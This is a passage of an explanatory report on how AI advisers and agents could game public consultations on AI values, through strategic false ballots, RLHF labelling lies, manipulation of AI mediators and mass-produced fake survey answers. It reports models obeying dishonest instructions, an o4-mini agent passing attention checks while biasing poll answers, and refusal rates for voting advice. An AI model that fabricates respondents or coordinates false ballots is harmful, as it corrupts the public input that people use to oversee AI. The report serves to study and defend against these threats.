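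In the third scenario, E gets the best room for $7.00, and C and D bear most of the loss. In the fourth, D and E report nearly equal values for every room, which is supposed to save them money. Their rents fall from $9.20 and $8.20 to $7.00 each, but they get the two worst rooms and lose more in room quality than they save, while the three honest housemates gain.

This demonstration had no control group. It shows that a widely available model would answer an openly exclusionary request and could produce numbers that changed the allocation. It doesn't show how often such advice works, or whether people without a chatbot would have done just as well by searching the web and experimenting on Spliddit's demo page. The researchers also chose the scenarios and wrote the request, and they knew more about the algorithm than the user they were imitating would. A controlled study would give ordinary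 people the same task, randomly assign an assistant to half of them, and compare how much each group gained, measured by participants' own valuations.

### A benchmark that still needs results

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a more systematic test, which scores a model's ballot against an exhaustive search. The test has 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting (in which people mark every option they accept), instant-runoff and a Copeland method. The model sees the other four ballots and the real preferences of the voter it represents. A profitable false ballot exists in exactly half of the elections.

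The benchmark has four main measures:

- The discovery rate is the share of manipulable elections in which the model submits a ballot that gets its voter a better winner.
- The optimal rate is the share of those elections in which it gets the best winner any ballot could have achieved.
- The near-miss rate is the share of those elections in which it submits a valid false ballot that brings no gain.
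- The false manipulation rate covers the other half of the elections, where no misreport can help, and counts how often the model submits one anyway.

In the earlier Borda example, two of the fifth voter's 24 possible ballots made A win outright. If B wins ties, each of those two ballots would count as both a discovery and an optimal result. The honest ballot would count as neither, and the other 21 would be near misses.

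The paper reports no measured results for language models. It gives only reference points for judging future ones:

| Strategy | Discovery | Optimal | Near-miss | False manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote honestly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick any valid ballot at random | 22.0% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Search every ballot | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that discovered 20% of the opportunities would thus have done no better than chance. The random figures also vary by rule, from 12.8% under Borda to 29.9% under instant-runoff. The benchmark includes a fixed number of manipulable elections for each rule and doesn't measure how common they are, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the neural-network study. An organiser who compared rules by discovery rate alone might choose one that offers more opportunities for manipulation.

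### What researchers have measured in current models

Nobody seems to have published results from this benchmark for current models, or from an equivalent test on ballots. The nearest evidence comes from matching, where a rule assigns people to schools or jobs according to the preferences they report. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit rankings in markets with five applicants and five places. The agents knew everyone's preferences, and the researchers ran each setting 100 times.

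The agents mostly reported their true preferences when that was their best strategy. Deferred acceptance, for example, is strategyproof for applicants and makes no place final until the end. In the settings that can be compared with an earlier human experiment, agents reported truthfully under this rule about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people. When applicants chose in random order, the agents were truthful at least 99% of the time. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy unprompted, presumably because the theory was in their training data.

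Under the Boston rule, which makes each place final as soon as it is awarded, many agents misreported, and their misreports often got them a better place. An applicant who lists a popular school first and misses out may find their second choice already full, so they may do better by listing a safer school first. Profitable misreports are harder to spot under a more complicated rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. Agents misreported less often under that rule, with 87% of reports truthful, and their misreports frequently left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or overthought it. They ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting off, so it may do better in ordinary use, and newer models probably would too.

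*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports results for two small Llama models in a bidding task where honest bids were the best policy. One model's winning bid was truthful in 1 of 30 trials, and the other's was truthful in all 30. A single result for "AI agents" would have hidden that difference. An early run also gave the honest model a falsely low score because the marking program read the first number in each reply instead of the last.

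The evidence on whether an assistant would refuse to write a false ballot is indirect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people delegated tasks in which cheating paid. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that models obeyed fully dishonest instructions 58% to 98% of the time, compared with 25% to 40% for human agents. Built-in safeguards did little, and a ban on dishonesty had to be very specific to work. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long superseded.

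Assistants can be much more cautious about politics. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, an undated online analysis, GPT-5.2 declined to recommend a US party in 67% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 92%. But organisers shouldn't rely on refusals to prevent false ballots. A user who asks for a misreport has already decided what they want and needs only a calculation. They could describe the task as a puzzle about points, or use an open-weight model. Strategic voting is also legal in most settings and many people consider it legitimate, so there is a fair argument that an assistant should help.

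### Testing a planned consultation

No published figure will fit a particular consultation, so an organiser has to test the actual process before it opens. The studies above provide most of what this test needs.

1. Write the whole aggregation rule as a program, including ties, grouping and any step that a model performs.
2. Generate realistic electorates by resampling ballots from a pilot or an earlier round. Random rankings are easier to produce but may give a misleading picture of how close the result will be.
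3. Give one simulated participant real preferences, with a value for every possible result, and search for that person's best ballot.
4. Ask several current models to advise this person. Vary what they know, from the published rules alone to last year's data, running totals and finally every ballot.
5. Vary the request too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to compare a plain instruction to vote honestly, an invitation to get the best winner, a reminder that honesty matters, and a prompt that casts the model as a voting expert.
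6. Count refusals and warnings separately from honest ballots, and read a sample of replies by hand to catch marking errors.
7. Repeat the test with 10 and then 50 advised participants, once with separate advisers and once with a shared one.

The models should be able to run code, because real agents can. The request should also sound like one from a real user. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) has a useful design for a related problem. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised people who faced an automated decision without knowing its formula.

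If a profitable misreport exists in 2% of simulated electorates, the organiser would have to generate about 20,000 electorates to find 400 that can be manipulated. That is enough to estimate how often a model finds a profitable misreport to within about 5 percentage points. Checking all 20,000 takes little compute when each search is quick, and only the 400 selected cases need to go to the models. In a Polis-style process, where nobody can search every possible ballot, the models' ballots have to be compared with the best one that a long search finds, and a capable model may find a better one.

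The organiser should then return to the natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 electorates, 20 would be manipulable, and an adviser with a 60% discovery rate would help its user in 12. If it also recommended a false ballot in 10% of the other 980, it would produce 98 false ballots that could not help the user. If 14 of those made the result worse for the user, the advice would do harm more often than good. Even then, the organiser would have a problem, because the published data would contain more than 100 false opinions for every 1,000 people who took advice.

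This procedure measures what models can do, but not how many participants will ask them to do it. To measure that, the organiser needs to randomly assign people to take part with or without an assistant, and ask for their real views in a separate questionnaire that has no effect on the result. Some may lie there too, but they have less reason to.

### Whether equal access to advice levels the field

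If false ballots sometimes benefit the people who cast them, one response is to give everyone the same adviser. Verma and Unnikrishnan argue partly for this. They say strategic skill used to require training or expensive help, and a chatbot offers it to anyone who can describe what they want. They suggest that community groups could use chatbots to help low-income families or immigrants deal with complicated allocation systems.

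Research on school admissions lends this some support. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of the research, reports that manipulable rules lead to widespread strategic behaviour, often at the expense of less informed families. Free advice could narrow that gap. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested honest voting advice for Germans and found that a language model's recommendations brought votes closer to people's policy views, most of all among those with little formal education or interest in politics. But the study only simulated the use of this advice, and in practice the people who would benefit most would have to ask for it. When many people use the same adviser, its biases can also spread among them. The model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than a method based on expert ratings did, and almost never suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and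 the BSW.

Verma and Unnikrishnan doubt that access alone would be enough. A user has to know that strategy matters, ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and find allies. In their first scenario, for example, A's request depended on having B and C ready to cooperate. People with education and connections are better placed to do all of this, so the same tool may widen the gap.

Equal access could also produce a fair but bad result. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (2025) studies markets with n students under the Boston rule. With honest lists, the average student gets roughly their log n-th choice. When everyone is strategic, the average can be on the order of n / log n in some stable outcomes, meaning outcomes where no student can do better by changing only their own list. For 1,000 students, these expressions come to about 7 and 145, though they describe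 how the averages grow and aren't forecasts. Other stable outcomes are nearly as good as honesty, but a population of well-advised students could still end up in one of the bad ones.

The case for giving everyone free strategic advice is therefore strongest for people who act alone, but their ballots seldom change the result of a large consultation anyway. Organised groups would keep an advantage because their members can follow one plan. Agents might eventually find like-minded strangers and coordinate them, which would weaken that advantage but add many more coalitions. The consultation's organiser could test this by comparing participants who have separate advisers with participants who share one. Until someone does, free strategic advice looks like a poor substitute for a voting rule that leaves less to gain from false ballots.

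## Choosing a rule that makes false answers less profitable

How well a rule can protect against false answers depends mostly on what people submit. If they choose between two options or rate something on a single scale, an organiser can completely remove an individual's incentive to lie. If they choose between AI answers, the known protection is approximate and needs strong assumptions. There is no comparable guarantee yet for written opinions. The protective rules also have drawbacks, usually because they ignore how strongly people feel.

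### Two options

Suppose a consultation asks whether a chatbot should give its own view on political questions when a user asks for it, and adopts whichever of "yes" and "no" gets more votes. A participant who wants "yes" can never do better by voting "no". If the other participants are evenly split, an honest vote wins and a false one loses. If they differ by one vote, a false vote produces a tie instead of a win, or a loss instead of a tie. With any bigger gap, both ballots give the same result. A strategic adviser therefore can't find a better ballot than the honest one. A group of people who all want "yes" can't gain by lying either.

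Most consultations have to settle many questions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a separate vote on each question is still strategyproof if extra support for an answer never counts against it. The model assumes that a participant's satisfaction is a sum over the questions, so nobody's opinion on one depends on the outcome of another. But real rules sometimes interact. For example, someone may want a chatbot to discuss medicine doses only if it must also recommend seeing a doctor. That person's best vote on doses depends on how the vote on recommending a doctor will go, so an adviser who can predict that outcome becomes useful again.

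Separate votes also leave an opening for coalitions, as this example with five people and three proposed rules shows:

| Participant | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | No | No |
| Q | No | Yes | No |
| R | No | No | Yes |
| S | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 |

P, Q and R each dislike two of the three adopted rules. If all three vote "no" on everything, every rule fails by 3 votes to 2, and each of them gets their way on two questions instead of one. None of them could have gained alone. In a secret ballot, P would be tempted to break the deal, because an honest "yes" on rule 1 would get P their way on all three questions. But an AI agent that submits the ballots for P, Q and R can make sure nobody breaks it.

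The 2023 Polis votes didn't have this protection because the statements competed for 95 places, even though voting "Agree" or "Disagree" looks like a ballot with two options. An organiser could provide it by adopting every statement that a fixed share of all voters supports. The list of rules might then be very short or very long, and strong feelings would give a small minority no extra weight.

### Ratings on a scale

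Suppose the five honest ratings of how freely a chatbot should offer political opinions are now 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean (the ordinary average) and the median are both 5. If the person at 6 falsely answers 10, again only the mean changes, rising to 5.8.

Averaging the ratings produces a worse record of opinion when everybody has an adviser. The people at 2 and 4 want a lower result, so they report 0, and the people at 6 and 8 want a higher one, so they report 10. The person at 5 stays honest. The mean of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 is still 5 because the example is symmetric, and nobody can do better by changing their own rating. But four of the five ballots are false, and they make the group look much more divided than it is.

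The median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has one best point and likes results less the further they lie from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black was the first to show this, in 1948, according to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023). He also showed that the median beats every other point on the scale in a head-to-head majority vote.

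Organisers can use rules other than the plain median. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules under which each person submits only their best point. Organisers would naturally want such a rule to be strategyproof, to treat everyone alike, and never to pick a result when another would suit everybody better. With n participants, the rules that meet all three conditions are exactly those that add n − 1 fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median of the whole set. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these fixed ballots phantom voters. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions for scales that allow only certain points, such as whole numbers.

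For five people, there are four phantoms. With two at 0 and two at 10, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median, 5. With three at 0 and one at 10, the ballots and phantoms together are 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, and the result is 4. The chatbot then gets only as much freedom as at least four of the five people want it to have. An organiser can therefore require more than a bare majority for a permissive rule and keep the method strategyproof, provided they fix the phantoms before seeing any ballots.

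*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) notes that the median is also group-strategyproof on a single scale, which means no coalition can coordinate false ratings in a way that benefits all its members. This doesn't hold for a questionnaire with several scales and a median for each, where P, Q and R could make the same kind of deal as before.

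The median is less sensitive than the mean to honest changes of opinion. If the people at 2 and 4 learn something alarming and honestly change their ratings to 0, the mean falls to 3.8 but the median doesn't move. A false answer can also still get someone a result they prefer when preferences have more than one peak. Suppose the person at 2 is replaced by someone who thinks a chatbot should never offer opinions, but would rather have it speak freely about everything than pick and choose. If this person honestly answers 0, the median is 5, the point they like least, but a false 10 moves it to 6, which they prefer. A pilot can check for such views by asking people how they feel about several points on the scale, instead of only asking for their favourite.

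Organisers should also tell participants that exaggeration is pointless. Strategyproofness means lying can't help a participant, but it often doesn't hurt them either, and the person whose true answer is 6 loses nothing by writing 10 out of habit.

If people rank three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a general way to remove the incentive for false rankings. But if the options lie on a line, such as "never", "only when asked" and "freely", the organiser can avoid the problem by taking the median of people's first choices. Otherwise the best available protection is a method that leaves little to gain from a false ranking, such as Minimax or Split Cycle, which were hard for Holliday and colleagues' neural networks to manipulate.

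### Choices that train a reward model

Many developers collect comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the AI system to give answers that score highly.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the fullest analysis of lying in this process. Each of k labellers judges n pairs of answers, which the developer chose in advance. A labeller's taste consists of weights on known features of an answer, and the answer's score is the sum of each weight times the amount of that feature. Labellers choose with some randomness:

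probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

A labeller has a 73% chance of picking the better answer when the scores differ by 1, and over 99% when they differ by 5. The developer can therefore infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. A labeller misreports by judging all the pairs as if their own weights were different. Labellers want the final system to behave as they like, and the developer wants the behaviour with the highest average score across labellers.

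The paper's smallest example has two labellers. Suppose one cares only about directness and the other only about caution, each with a weight of 1.

| | Directness | Caution | Direct labeller's score | Cautious labeller's score | Honest total | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A developer who adds up the scores picks A. If the direct labeller pretends to dislike caution by reporting a weight of −1, A's total drops to 0.5 and B wins. That labeller's real score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other labeller scores 0. A very similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to do as well as possible for the least satisfied labeller.

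One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose 100 labellers put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and one other labeller cares only about a pet cause. Answer A is accurate. Answer B barely mentions the cause and is full of headings, which nobody cares about. If the last labeller claims a weight of 100 on headings, B narrowly wins under the paper's construction, and the total score based on everyone's true weights falls from about 100 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

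This needs a method that lets one person's claimed weight match everyone else's combined. The labeller can easily claim that much weight by always picking the answer with more headings, while the honest people, whose preferences are milder, pick the accurate answer about 73% of the time. An AI agent doing the labelling would never pick the other answer by mistake.

Both methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues show can be manipulated try to account for differences between labellers. Ordinary RLHF pools all the choices without tracking who made them, so a labeller gains less influence by being perfectly consistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that pooled training can behave like a Borda count and so still reward misreports. But Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled RLHF amounts to a separate vote on each question and is strategyproof if labellers always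 choose consistently and the training pairs resemble the questions the system will face.

The two findings seem to differ because they assume different uses of the reward model. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a system trained on a 70–30 split gives the majority's answer about 70% of the time on average. It no longer matches the split if developers push it towards the top-scoring answer every time.

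### What full protection costs, and a median that gets close

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average score. If 1,000 labellers each have a different favourite behaviour but share a second choice they like almost as much, that second choice would nearly satisfy everyone. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries, however, strategyproof methods would usually fail to choose it. Following one labeller satisfies one person in 1,000, and a pair of behaviours fixed in advance will rarely include the compromise if there are many candidates. Drawing lots among such methods does no better.

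Wojtowicz and colleagues find the same weakness in rules that adopt the choice of a randomly drawn person. The loss has no limit when a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited. But some of the 2,387 people who judged chatbot answers ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

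To escape the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use a median. Their algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is the set of weights that best explains a labeller's choices:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately.
2. Work out the range of weights that fit that labeller's choices reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
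4. Score each possible behaviour by the worst of these medians, and pick the behaviour with the best worst-case score.

With plenty of data, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The system shows more of a feature if most labellers have a positive weight on it, and less if most have a negative one. The labeller who claimed to love headings would achieve nothing, because the median weight on headings would stay at zero.

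The guarantee requires that the developer knows the relevant features and that people's scores are weighted sums of them. The system must be able to show more or less of any feature without affecting the others. If more caution always means less directness, a labeller may lie about one to change the other. Each labeller's pairs must also cover everything the system might end up doing, because a lie could steer it anywhere. Ordinary RLHF guarantees need good data only about the best behaviour.

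Under these conditions, the most a labeller can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller, leaving aside a logarithmic term and a factor for how well the pairs cover the possible behaviours. Some gain remains because estimation errors can make a slightly negative weight look positive. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeller halves the limit. In OpenAI's survey, a participant who ranked four replies to each of 20 prompts supplied 120 comparisons. With 15 features, √(15/120) is about 0.35, which is a loose limit if each feature runs from −1 to 1. The guarantee covers only one labeller acting alone, so deals like the one between P, Q and R remain possible.

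The paper's guarantee about the quality of the result is weaker still for a large consultation. One term in the possible loss grows as k × √(d/n), so if the number of labellers rises from 100 to 1,000, each person must make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that term steady. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the method may do much better in practice, but the theorem is not assurance of a good result with 1,000 people making 120 comparisons each.

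The proof also has a gap because it assumes that the median weight approaches the average as more labellers join, which is false when opinion is lopsided. If 60% of people have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 4, the median is −1 and the average is +1, however many people take part. The method would then move the system in the wrong direction by the paper's own standard. This doesn't affect the limit on what a liar can gain, but the claim that the method converges to the best behaviour needs a further condition, such as opinions spread evenly around the average.

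### Rewarding people for honest answers

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to reward honesty by adjusting each labeller's influence over time according to how accurate their past answers were. Their 2026 paper applies this to questions such as whether a road is congested, which the platform can check later against road sensors. For such questions, they show that taking the median answer does badly over time because it never gives more weight to people whose past answers were accurate. The method doesn't suit disputes about values, because no later measurement can show, for example, whether a chatbot should have offered its opinion on abortion.

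Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to those of other participants, so it doesn't need a correct answer. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a participant's ranking with that of one randomly drawn peer and pay for each pair of items that both put in the same order. The rankings A B C D and A C B D, for example, agree on five pairs out of six. They prove that honesty pays best in a broad class of models, including standard ones in which people's rankings scatter around a shared order. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) design a scheme for yes-or-no answers in which honesty pays best even if people don't value each extra dollar equally.

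These schemes are poorly suited to disputes about values. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls the assumption that everyone starts from the same expectations the "biggest barrier" to using peer prediction in practice. Someone who knows their view is unusual may earn more by reporting the common one. The payment also has to outweigh the wish to influence the result. A few cents might be enough for the lone participant in the earlier example, whose misreport is worth two cents on average, but not for a campaign that wants to change what a chatbot tells millions of people.

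*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) addresses the wish for influence directly by charging participants for the costs their answers impose on everyone else. As with the median method, asking four times as many questions halves the remaining gain from lying. The paper tests the idea on local electricity markets, where people expect to pay and be paid. In a public consultation, it would mean charging people for influence over an AI system's values, which would be hard to defend.

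A developer who uses none of this can't count on noticing the damage later. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on data in which a random share of the choices had been swapped. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved only when about 16% of the data was swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A group that swapped its choices only on one political topic, rather than at random, would make up a much smaller share of the data but might dominate that topic.

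### Written opinions and AI mediators

An AI mediator is a model that reads participants' opinions and drafts statements the group may agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
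2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a method such as Schulze's, which is based on head-to-head majorities.
5. The participants see one or more of the top statements, rank them if there are several, and write critiques. The system drafts revised statements and repeats the process.

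Most of the votes in this process are therefore predictions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the evaluations involved over 5,700 participants and that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. According to Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to that success. A misstated opinion also has much of its effect in that election.

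Suppose a participant would happily accept a chatbot that gives political opinions when asked, but would prefer one that never does. If this person writes that any political opinion from a machine is intolerable, the reward model will probably rank every compromise near the bottom for them. The drafting model reads the same text, so the false opinion can also change which compromises it writes. The participant can mislead the system again when ranking the statements and writing critiques. Critiques may be the most tempting place to do this. Tessler and colleagues report that the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight after the critique round, so a participant could gain by posing as a dissenter.

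The choice of counting method offers some protection. An earlier version of the system added up each person's likely approval of a statement, which Tessler and colleagues note may reward people who overstate their feelings. A ranking limits exaggeration, since the worst anyone can do to a statement is put it last. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to rankings, and in this system the participant influences the ranking through a model whose response to a given sentence is hard to predict.

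An AI adviser could use trial and error to find the version of a user's opinion that gets the best result from the mediator. It could write 20 versions and run each through a copy of the mediator with 50 guesses at what the other participants think. At ten seconds a run, these 1,000 runs would take under three hours, or much less in parallel. The adviser wouldn't need the original system, because anyone can build a similar mediator from ordinary chatbots, and the deliberation questions and data from the 2024 study are public. It is unclear how well advice based on the copy would work on the real mediator.

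Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere opinions. They don't know what a rational strategy would look like, how often people would use one, or how to detect it. The system's complexity makes the effects of strategic behavior hard to predict. They don't assume these would all be bad, since strategic voting sometimes encourages people to build coalitions and reach consensus. They expect that some participants could learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, without understanding the theory. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to manipulate the system, and for research on ways to encourage honesty or to allow for dishonesty in the count.

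Some safeguards that make a mediator fairer could also help a liar. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes. This would most help people whose rankings the model predicts badly, for instance because they don't write in standard English. But it would also let a strategic participant see exactly how each change of wording affects the prediction. An organiser could limit the number of corrections, much as Zaghouani proposes a basic limit of three challenges per person per round.

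Zaghouani also proposes removing a contribution and regenerating the text to see what changes. Repeating this several times to allow for randomness would show an organiser which opinions had unusual influence, although an honest and original argument would also stand out. Having participants vote on the finished statement is a simpler check. If they can only accept it or keep the existing rule, that vote is strategyproof on its own, but it can't bring back a better compromise that the simulated election discarded.

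Splitting a larger consultation into small groups could also let a minority control the result. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in ten clusters of ten. If every level followed its majority, 216 people could decide the outcome by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't work by simple majority, so the real number could be quite different, but an organiser should still assign seats at random and not let groups sign up together.

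### When one organiser has many ballots

None of these rules stops one organiser from submitting many ballots. If the person who answered 8 adds four invented participants who all answer 10 to the five honest ratings, the median rises from 5 to 8, even though the organiser reported their own view honestly. A majority vote on two options is equally vulnerable, as is a median over labellers when some of them are fake. Rules that resist fake identities have to limit how much an extra ballot can add, which is hard to do without also reducing the influence of real people who happen to agree.

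## Estimating what mass-produced submissions can change

How many fake votes an attacker needs depends mostly on how close the real vote is. Suppose N real people answer a yes-or-no question, and a share p of them choose the more popular side. That side leads by Np − N(1 − p) votes, or N(2p − 1). Each fake vote for the other side cuts the lead by one, so the result reverses when

fake votes > N × (2p − 1)

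If 1,000 people split 55% to 45% on whether a chatbot should give its own political opinions, the lead is 100 votes, so 101 fake submissions for the minority side would reverse it. The calculation leaves out people who answer "don't know". The table shows how many fake submissions would produce a tie in other cases, and one more would reverse the result.

| Real split | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 52,000 people | Fakes as a share of all votes |
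|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 20 | 200 | 1,040 | 2% |
| 55–45 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,200 | 9% |
| 60–40 | 200 | 2,000 | 10,400 | 17% |
| 80–20 | 600 | 6,000 | 31,200 | 38% |

The last column applies when a survey company recruits a fixed number of people, because each fake participant then takes a real person's place. In a sample of 1,000 that would otherwise split 55–45, about 91 fakes are enough to reverse the majority.

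Fake submissions have more effect under some other rules. With four options and a Borda count, a ballot that ranks the runner-up first and the leader last narrows the gap between them by 3 points, so 50 such ballots erase a lead of 150 points. The group-aware rule from the 2023 Polis exercise, with its cut-off of about 0.723, can be even easier to manipulate. Suppose 90% of the larger group agree with a statement, and so do 81% of a smaller group of 300. The score is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and three fake participants who are placed in the smaller group and disagree would push it below the cut-off. The software would place them there only if they voted like that group on other statements, but an AI agent could easily do this work that a person would find tedious.

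The median is harder to shift. If 50 fake submissions all answer 10 in a consultation of 1,000 people, the median moves up only 25 places in the ordered list of honest ratings. When many people give the same middling answer, the median rating may not change.

### When officials look for themes

The formula doesn't apply to written answers that nobody counts as votes. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) shows how officials often handle them. Respondents could write up to 300 words in each of 27 boxes. Software grouped individuals' comments with similar wording, then at least two officials looked at each group alongside sample quotes and gave it a theme. The published response listed the main themes separately for people who agreed and people who disagreed with a proposal, mostly without numbers.

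An attacker can get a theme into a list of the most common ones with few fake comments. Suppose 300 people comment on a draft rule, staff report the five most common themes, and the fifth appears in 20 comments. An attacker could put a new theme in the report with 21 fake comments, even if 95% of the real commenters would reject it. Reversing a 95–5 vote among the same 300 people would take 271 fake votes.

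A flood of submissions can also cause staff to miss important points. If five of 500 genuine comments raise an unusual but important problem, and staff have time to read 100 comments picked at random, they have a 67% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If an attacker adds 4,500 generated comments, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker doesn't need to argue for anything in particular, since irrelevant comments also take up reading time.

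A language model can read every comment, so the organiser doesn't have to rely on a sample. But it may treat a point as important because many comments repeat it, and no formula can predict how many repetitions that takes. An organiser can measure this by adding 10, 50 and then 200 generated comments to a copy of the real ones and rerunning the summary each time.

Volume matters least when staff judge each comment only on its reasons. In a consultation like Microsoft's, one good argument could change a clause, and ninety-nine paraphrases of it should add nothing. Mass production then helps an attacker mainly by giving them more chances to find a persuasive argument. It is hard to know whether staff read this way, because a hundred people making the same complaint looks like evidence that the complaint matters, and it often is when the people are real.

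### A few dollars' worth of fake poll answers

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested how well a program running on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, could pass for a survey participant. In each run, the program played a person with an invented age, income, education, home state and political party. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots, 300 times each. The program failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

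Westwood then added an instruction to favour one party. Without it, 38.3% of the invented people preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. The share rose to 97.3% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. Their stated party affiliations hardly changed, so an analyst checking the sample's political balance would have seen nothing odd.

The best-known result concerns seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Depending on the poll, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate led, and 55 to 97 would have pushed the new result beyond the margin of error. At about five cents per completed survey, 52 fake respondents would cost about $2.60.

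These figures come from a calculation, and no fake respondents entered a real poll. They match what the reversal formula predicts, because 10 to 52 votes in a sample of 1,599 people correspond to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The same number of fakes would not reverse an 80–20 result. Westwood's contribution is the evidence that each fake could pass the usual quality checks for very little money.

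Averaging several polls doesn't remove the problem. Westwood simulated ten polls of about 1,500 people each and found that fewer than 30 fake responses in each of five polls could make a narrow lead look like a statistical tie. A developer that tracks the trend in a yearly survey should expect the same weakness if an attacker can submit fake responses in more than one year.

The five cents covers only the answers, and an attacker also needs accounts that the survey company selects for the survey. Westwood acknowledges this and thinks surveys open to anyone are most at risk, while samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune. To save time, Westwood generated the experimental answers without running each one through a live survey page, but the paper includes a complete demonstration on the survey platform Qualtrics.

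### Whether such agents are already in survey panels

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues dispute how much this proves in *Reply to Westwood* (2026). They distinguish between real people who use a chatbot to help them answer, agents that complete a single survey after someone gives them the link, and agents that stay undetected in a survey company's panel. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. An agent in a panel would need an account with a believable history, and would have to keep answering surveys while the company compared its device and behaviour with everyone else's.

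When the public is asked what values AI should follow, a person who uses a chatbot to phrase an opinion still has one vote, but an agent with its own account adds another. An attacker needs dozens of accounts in the same sample, so one successful completion doesn't show that the attack on seven polls would work.

Rothschild and colleagues also complain that nobody can check the main claims because Westwood withheld the code. This seems overstated. According to Westwood's paper, the code that generates and analyses the answers is available, and only the scripts that enter them into a live survey are withheld. Outsiders can therefore test the quality of the answers, but will find it harder to test whether the whole system works in practice.

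Some of the five critics have a stake in the question. Andrew Gordon works for the survey company Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise it, as both declared. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' reply in May 2026, and they then posted it as submitted.

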